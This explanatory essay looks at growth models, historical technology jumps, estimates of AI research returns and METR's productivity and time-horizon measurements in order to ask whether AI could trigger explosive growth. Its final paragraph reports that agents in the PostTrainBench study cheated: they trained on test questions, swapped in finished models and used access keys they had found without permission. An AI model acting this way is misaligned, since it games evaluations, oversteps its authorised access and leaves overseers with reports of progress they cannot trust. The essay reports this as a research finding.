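Economic growth of 3% a year is recent. Roodman points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Some forecasters think this acceleration suggests that growth could speed up again, most likely because of AI. Others look at the history of individual inventions to see how often progress jumps.

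### More people, more ideas

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration with a feedback loop between people and inventions. He assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something however many people there are, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then improves twice as fast when there are twice as many people. He also assumed, following Malthus, that better technology feeds more people until income per person is back where it started. If p is population, A is technology, g is research productivity per person and α measures how strongly output depends on labour, then

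growth rate of A = gp

growth rate of p = gp/(1 − α)

Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is faster than exponential.

Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster, using estimates of world population from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 people, to 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people (95% range roughly 0.47 to 0.58). This relationship fits most of history but not the present. It implies growth of more than 4% a year for today's population of a little over 8 billion, but the actual rate is about 1%.

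Growth of this kind reaches infinity if nothing interrupts it. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used a similar curve in the 1960 population model that Thorstad cites, and predicted, apparently in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer never made such a forecast. In the fuller version of his model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise, and richer families have fewer children.

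Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500, their technology ranked in the same order as their land areas, and so presumably their initial populations. The chance of a random match is 1 in 24. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. When he set his equation to reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, it gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the 0.36 that historians estimate. The experiment supports the idea that more people produce more inventions, but not the exact equation.

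### One curve or several eras

Hanson, who later argued with Yudkowsky about take-off, saw a series of separate eras in the same history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three successive exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC.

| Era | Doubling time of output | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | From the start of the data |
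| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this fit, the industrial doubling time is shorter than any the world economy has achieved, because the change from farming to industry is slow and still under way.

Each era grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. If another era follows the same pattern, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In one of Hanson's illustrations, the new era's effect on growth is barely noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

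That range looks precise only because it comes from three earlier speed-ups, one of which is the growth of animal brains. An alternative fit with four curves gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years. The start date is even less certain. Hanson estimated that the next era would begin in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on what he assumed the eras have in common. In this version of the paper, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change would probably come within a century. In his later abstract, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly" suggests one.

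Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving out random shocks, his equation is

growth rate of y = s·y^B

where y is world output and s is a constant. Any B above zero leads to a mathematical singularity. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%.

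Roodman added the random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, and hoped they would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but they made almost no difference. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063, and the chance that it never comes is about 1 in 10^69. These odds assume that the equation is right, so they leave out the main uncertainty, which is whether growth follows some other curve.

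The model fits recent growth poorly. For each date, Roodman refitted it using only earlier data and simulated what would come next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, but every figure since 1990 has been low compared with the simulations. Without shocks, a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but actual growth averaged 3.7% from 2000 to 2019. Hanson's fit is also too high, implying growth of nearly 6% in 2020.

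Roodman has a theoretical reason to expect acceleration. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so over the next generation all four rise from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold (3 × 3) to 36. Growth keeps speeding up as long as some output is invested in better technology, though output never becomes infinite if every round takes a generation. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy could use up, output soared and then collapsed. He interprets the infinity as a sign of instability and considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

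Hanson's three-era model fits past growth better than a simple accelerating curve, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%. But it has about eight adjustable parameters to the curve's three, so it should fit better even if growth accelerated continuously throughout history. Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution is at least as consistent with the evidence. A commenter on the essay replies that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are best, and that separate exponentials fit this period badly.

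Which explanation is right matters for AI. If growth rates rise with the size of the economy, growth should start accelerating again after the recent steady period. If a few particular inventions raised growth rates, history shows that another jump is possible but gives little idea of when it would come.

### Guesswork about the distant past

Garfinkel mainly objects to the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer used population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had "not often" just pulled numbers out of the sky.

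An error in one population estimate can make growth appear to speed up when it actually slowed. Kremer's table lists a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, average growth rose from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% a year between then and 1500. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, average growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034% a year.

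Kremer answers that random errors would bias the data against his conclusion. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. This is a good defence against random errors, but historians who fill gaps with guesses may make the same error repeatedly. His claim that Stone Age growth must have been tiny, whatever the exact figures, is stronger.

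All three models depend on overlapping guesses about how many people were alive, so Hanson's output series doesn't provide an independent check. His series comes from the economist Brad De Long, who estimated early output from population figures by assuming a relation between population growth and income. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people living on $400 a year each.

The forecasts also depend on which period of history the data come from. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates an accelerating curve from different periods. The curve reaches infinite growth between 1700 and 2000 when extrapolated from data for the years 0 to 500, around 2100 from data for 500 to 1000, and in the late twentieth century from data for 1300 to 1950.

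These objections do not change the fact that growth is far faster now than before the Industrial Revolution. The shape of the growth curve before 1500 is largely unknown.

### Falling birth rates and artificial workers

Kremer's loop depends on extra output producing extra people, and that link broke in the twentieth century. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Output per person in the United States, long one of the leading economies, has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820.

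Roodman replies that economists have no convincing theory of why growth should be steady. The standard models produce steady growth because they assume that technology or population grows at a constant rate. Yet American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed roughly steady. Steady growth could therefore be temporary, though it could end in a slowdown as well as an acceleration.

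Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* explains that AI might let extra output pay for extra workers again. Ord notes that models of a software-driven intelligence explosion use AI labour where older growth models use population. Rising incomes lead people to have fewer children, but they would not lead companies to run fewer AI systems.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in assumptions can overturn such results. Suppose output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. Growth accelerates towards infinity if α is slightly above 1 and eventually fades if it is slightly below. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of infinite growth, but a weaker reason to expect slow growth. With an α of 0.95, a stock of machines that at first grew by 30% a year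 would still be growing by about 21% a year after a thousandfold increase. The harder condition to meet is that AI must be able to replace nearly all human work, and the history of population growth cannot show whether it will.

### Sudden jumps in past inventions

Separate evidence concerns whether AI ability might jump suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, measures a jump by how many years sooner it arrived than the earlier trend predicted. For example, if a technology that had been gaining two units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

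The researchers examined 38 trends and found large, robust discontinuities in 12 of them. Ten events produced them all.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | First colossal stone building in Egypt |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 | Cable replaced ships |
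| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 | A cable that lasted |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | About 230 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 | Planes gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | New design theory, valuable site |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New source of energy |
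| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 | Long range requires high speed |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | New class of materials |

A new technology may bring a jump in one measure but not in another. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

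Some jumps came from steady progress that had not previously affected the trend being measured. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but could not affect the transatlantic speed record until one could fly all the way. AI could produce a similar jump if its research skills improved for years while it still needed people for one essential step. Once it could do that step too, the earlier gains would all take effect together.

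Whether an advance counts as a jump can also depend on the curve it is compared with. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that warships had been following. That curve reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Ship size did not keep following it, and it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

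### A base rate for technology that improves its makers

Large, robust jumps occurred in about 0.1% of years in the average trend AI Impacts studied, and supplied about 14% of all progress. The share of progress is the better guide to AI, because AI can improve a great deal in a few years. On that basis, there is up to about a one-in-seven chance that AI would pass any given level of ability in a large jump. AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower.

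Product features such as ship size also had more discontinuities than other measures, averaging 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 when smaller and less certain ones are counted. This suggests that AI's overall usefulness will jump less often than scores on narrow tests. Neither of the two AI trends in the sample, chess ratings and image recognition, had a discontinuity of even ten years.

These base rates are a much weaker guide to what happens once AI does the research, because inventions such as bigger ships did not help anyone design the next one. The printing press is a closer comparison, because books help people invent things. Its clearest effect was on the rate of progress. The number of books produced in western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and afterwards it doubled every 43. Sharp changes in the rate of progress were common, occurring in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those,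 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

A feedback loop in AI research would also speed up progress, which could count as a jump under AI Impacts' method even if each system were only slightly better than the last. If progress became ten times as fast and nobody measured it for two years, the next measurement would be 18 years ahead of the old trend. A low base rate for jumps is therefore evidence against a sudden leap to human-level AI, but hardly any against a continuous take-off lasting a year or two.

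Farming may be the closest precedent for a technology that multiplies its own makers, since it fed more people, some of whom improved farming. A new generation of farmers grew up in about twenty years. Yet in Hanson's fit, output doubled only every 909 years, because each generation discovered so little. AI systems can be copied far faster than a child can be raised, but how fast they improve will also depend on how much each generation discovers.

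## Measured returns to AI research and the need for computing power

Even a vast AI workforce would improve AI slowly if its research yielded little. The growth models represent this yield as a single number, r, and predict that progress speeds up after full automation if r is above 1. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown.

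### Counting doublings

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues (2020) made comparisons of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that computer hardware, farming and drug development all needed much more research to keep improving at the same rate. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while annual research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings:

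r ≈ 21/4.2 = 5

Ideas can therefore get harder to find while r stays far above 1.

Chan and colleagues note that Bloom's team measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. A figure of 5 is therefore too high for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

### Estimates for three areas of AI

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured progress by how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given performance fell, and research labour by the number of papers published in each field, though Chan and colleagues describe the labour measure as a count of authors.

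Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models at the top. The 90% intervals are much wider:

| Field | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07–3.21 |

Two of the three intervals include values at which progress would slow after full automation. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because there is only one average rate of progress for each field. Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress, and a single average cannot show whether progress responded when the number of researchers changed.

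Computer chess is the field with the best data on progress, because ratings track the strength of its programs over time. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 0.83 for chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. The central value is below 1, though chess programs may be a poor guide to large neural networks.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. They estimated that the efficiency of training language models roughly triples each year, and that since late 2022 OpenAI's spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. To combine compute and staff into one measure of effort, they weighted each by its share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* takes the shares from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million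 for salaries. That puts compute at 59%, or about 75% after adjustments such as leaving out staff who do no research. With a middle value of 67%,

r ≈ 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Counting staff as the only input would give an r of 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. The same data can therefore yield an r above or below the threshold, depending on whether compute counts as research effort.

### Errors in both directions

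Most estimates of r are probably too high because researchers had more chips every year, and some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from the chips. Some ideas also work only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that initial training methods improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

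An extreme case shows how limited compute could hold back the gains from better algorithms. In this case, capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. If compute is fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect unless compute also increases.

Davidson lowered his estimate of r because each increase in hardware may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, and these discoveries would stop if hardware stopped growing. He points to image recognition, where OpenAI held the performance target fixed and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI estimated that it doubled every 9 months. If scale explained the whole difference and research effort grew equally fast in both cases, r would fall by 44%.

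Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after initial training, such as further training in particular skills or better software for using tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, which understates the gain if some discoveries need exceptional ability.

Counting papers could bias the result either way. Language models use "residual connections", which were inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind them. But including all of computer vision would add many irrelevant papers. Missing research matters only if it grew at a different rate from the research in the count. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research at AI companies, in which case adding academics to their OpenAI estimate would raise r.

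The rate of progress is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for initial training at small scale to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. Using the tenfold estimate in the OpenAI calculation raises r from 0.96 to 2.0. Tadepalli finds that learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion in his model, more than learning everything else would. None of his simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

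Published estimates mostly concern the cost of training a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running one, which may fall at a different rate.

### More researchers with the same chips

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, so a million new researchers might just have to wait for chips. This depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other.

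Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of labour, L, and one of compute, K, and both matter equally. A standard formula for its research effort is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(KL). Now keep compute at one unit and add labour:

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
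| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, the two are substitutes, and clever planning can make up for missing experiments. They are complements if it is below 1, and the shortage of compute eventually limits research output.

That ceiling may be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a year's progress at the old pace would take 12 days. This would count as an intelligence explosion in the sense of compressing years of progress into months, even with compute as a bottleneck. With a σ of 0.5, the pace could at most double. A σ below 1 therefore doesn't by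 itself rule out an explosion.

### Two readings of the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover parts of 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 2 will use four times as much compute per employee, while one with a σ of 0.5 will use only about 1.4 times as much.

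Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies shifted their spending heavily towards it. Taken at face value, this means compute is a good substitute for labour. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.58.

An alternative version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes that a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the company's leading model. Leading models grew so fast that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers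 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions lead to different conditions for unlimited acceleration on a fixed stock of chips:

| σ | What acceleration requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's share of research effort above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

The baseline permits a software-driven explosion if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are right. In the middle case, a labour share of one-third means that r must be above 3 for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill note that this is equivalent to dividing all their estimates by three, which puts them below the threshold of 1. The alternative version all but rules out unlimited acceleration, because it would require ideas to get easier to find. A fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and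 Wu consider implausible.

Neither the baseline nor the alternative is secure. Adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed σ, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct. But the alternative relies more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the compute used for training. This assumption makes the number of leading-edge experiments constant, and they warn that the resulting estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed.

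The assumed ratio also conflicts with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed the same from year to year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline result is less robust to changes in method than they report. Calculating compute prices differently lowers its σ from 2.58 to 0.89. With a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could be slightly above or below 1.

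### Learning from small experiments

A company could avoid the computing bottleneck if small experiments reliably predicted what works in large models. Suppose it has enough computing power for one full-size experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size were just as informative, it could run a thousand of them instead.

If the factor stays at a thousand, this helps less than it seems to, because the number of experiments stays fixed while the workforce grows, and Whitfill and Wu's condition for acceleration does not change. It would change if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already make some predictions from very small scales, using formulas called scaling laws. But these formulas mostly predict how a known method will perform with more compute. It is harder to tell whether a new method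 that looks useless in a small model would succeed in a large one, as the transformer example shows.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that experiments and training runs could therefore keep getting faster. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, this doesn't ease the shortage of computing power, because experiments must grow with the leading model, and better algorithms improve both in the same proportion. If tests on a model of fixed ability are informative enough, the same chips can run more of them each year. Both replies therefore depend on whether the size of a useful experiment has to grow with the leading model.

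Researchers could test this directly by trying many proposed improvements at several sizes and finding the smallest experiment that reliably picks out the ones that work at the largest size. They could then repeat the test as leading models grew to see whether that minimum size grew too. If it grew in proportion, the alternative version would be closer to the truth, and if it stayed the same, the baseline would be. Ho and Whitfill propose scaling experiments of this general kind, but few organisations have enough compute to include a full-sized training run.

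Another approach is to measure σ directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labour as well, using AI systems as the labour to save money. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but these managers have experience dividing real budgets.

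### Data and training time

AI companies may also run short of data. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress. Human demonstrations will be little help in training systems that surpass the demonstrators. In mathematics and programming, companies have got around this by letting models generate attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check. The same approach suits AI research, because a system can change a training program and measure the result. It suits biology less well, because the check may be a slow laboratory experiment.

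Some of the progress credited to algorithms may have come from better data. That would make a software-driven explosion less likely, according to Ho and Whitfill, though they add that AI systems could filter data, write new problems and build training environments. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to bring a one-time gain, while AI could keep producing material for later stages of training.

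Training time sets a separate limit, because a run can take three months or more. If better methods make training four times as efficient, a company can match the old model in about three weeks, train a much better model for the full three months, or halve the length of the run and still do the equivalent of twice as much training. If it took the last option for every new model, runs would shrink from 90 days to 45, then 22, then 11, while the models kept improving. This works only while discoveries come quickly enough to raise efficiency fourfold between models.

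### A ceiling on parallel research

Unlimited chips would eliminate the wait to run experiments, but other delays would remain. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that only a limited number of researchers can work usefully in parallel at any given time. A company that doubles all its factories can make at least twice as many goods by repeating the same work, whereas two research teams that make the same discovery achieve hardly more than one.

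AI research is limited partly by steps that have to happen in order, including the successive calculations within a training run. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time but don't make any single experiment faster. Trying every possibility at once is impossible, since even a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

The rest comes from coordination, because a million researchers each need a separate useful task and somebody has to combine their results. AI systems have an advantage because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their complete records. Trammell expects this advantage to raise the ceiling sharply when AI takes over research, but not to remove it.

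Such a ceiling would reduce the jump in speed at full automation. In the growth equation, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress about 16 times as fast when λ is 0.4. If at most 50 times as many researchers as before can usefully work in parallel, progress becomes only about five times as fast, even if the company can run more.

The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell calls the tools that raise it "parallelization technology" and gives the example of software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual condition on r still applies. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the workforce is developing, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

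In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of organising them, so past data contain little information about the ceiling that coordination imposes. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers could then see when extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and how far better coordination tools postpone that point.

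## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research

Researchers can learn little from past data on research effort about how much AI systems now add to it, because companies adopted AI tools while also buying chips and hiring staff. Controlled tests can separate these influences by timing the same people with and without AI, or by giving people and AI systems the same problem.

### Developers with and without AI

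*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers, who had worked on the large open-source projects in the trial for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

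Some earlier trials had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. Either count can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI may write longer code and people may split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks before the coin flip and measured

S = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saves time. They also asked the developers and outside experts to estimate S.

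| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Economists | −39% |
| Machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes took about 119 with AI, yet the developers afterward believed it had taken 80. This is a good reason to be wary of productivity figures based on workers' own impressions, including those from AI companies. The slowdown applies to a narrow case, because the developers knew their code extremely well and their projects had high standards.

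The first trial is also out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%). The 47 new developers took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

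Another developer described avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20. Suppose a developer has one task like this and nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. That figure could overstate the benefit, since the developer might not have done the long task without AI.

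METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* puts the overall speed-up at 6%, or about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. By early 2026 AI was probably saving these developers time, but the trial cannot establish how much.

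### How METR measures a time horizon

Tests of AI working alone avoid this problem, because nobody has to give up their tools. The best known is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR fits a curve to each agent's success rate, which in simplified form is

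chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon. If H is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

When an AI agent succeeds at a task that takes people two hours, it usually finishes much faster. Success rates vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

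| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | Not reported |

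In a January revision of its estimates, METR (2026) found that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17, respectively. The 3.6-fold rate includes the recent fast years, so growth before 2024 must have been slower. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong commentary, estimates that earlier growth at about threefold a year.

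The same commentary suggests that rapidly expanding reinforcement learning gave companies a temporary boost, and it predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth has not slowed much yet. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's update of 20 November 2026, the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The fastest growth in AI time horizons may be partly due to how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet,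 when the time horizon grew about twelvefold in nine months. It grew about fivefold in the next nine, which is slower but still a doubling every 3.7 months, so the easy stretch doesn't fully explain the acceleration.

### Why long tasks strain the method

Timing people on a week-long task means paying several experts for a week each. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had also solved almost all of the suite. When an agent does that, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond most of the data, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and its November update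 added longer ones.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long tasks take humans and found that doubling times always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, each horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the trend, which could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. Outsiders lack the data to check whether it did.

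The people whom METR times are also new to each task. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to a day's work by a new hire or contractor, who may need much longer than someone familiar with the project. This helps reconcile the time horizons with the 2025 trial, in which AI with a horizon of about an hour slowed down people with five years' experience of their code.

### Experiments on research problems

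METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, was an early direct comparison between AI agents and people on AI research. It has seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster. About 60 experts attempted them, for eight hours at a time. Given two hours in total for each problem, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. Given 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents produced working ideas quickly but gained less from extra time, which matters for long research projects because they depend on continued progress.

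*PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger part of making an AI system. This part, post-training, turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small raw model, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on one high-end chip. The agent had to find or create data, choose a training method, run the training and check the results on its own. The study used four raw models and seven benchmarks, which covered areas such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

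The models trained by the best agent scored 23.2% on average, against 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. The developers' versions were finished products, and no human team worked under the agents' ten-hour limit. However, the agents could train for a single benchmark, while the developers needed an all-round assistant. Starting from one raw model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max produced a version that scored 89% on a test of using software tools, beating the official version.

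Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An unsupervised research agent that cheated in these ways at a company could report progress it had not made.

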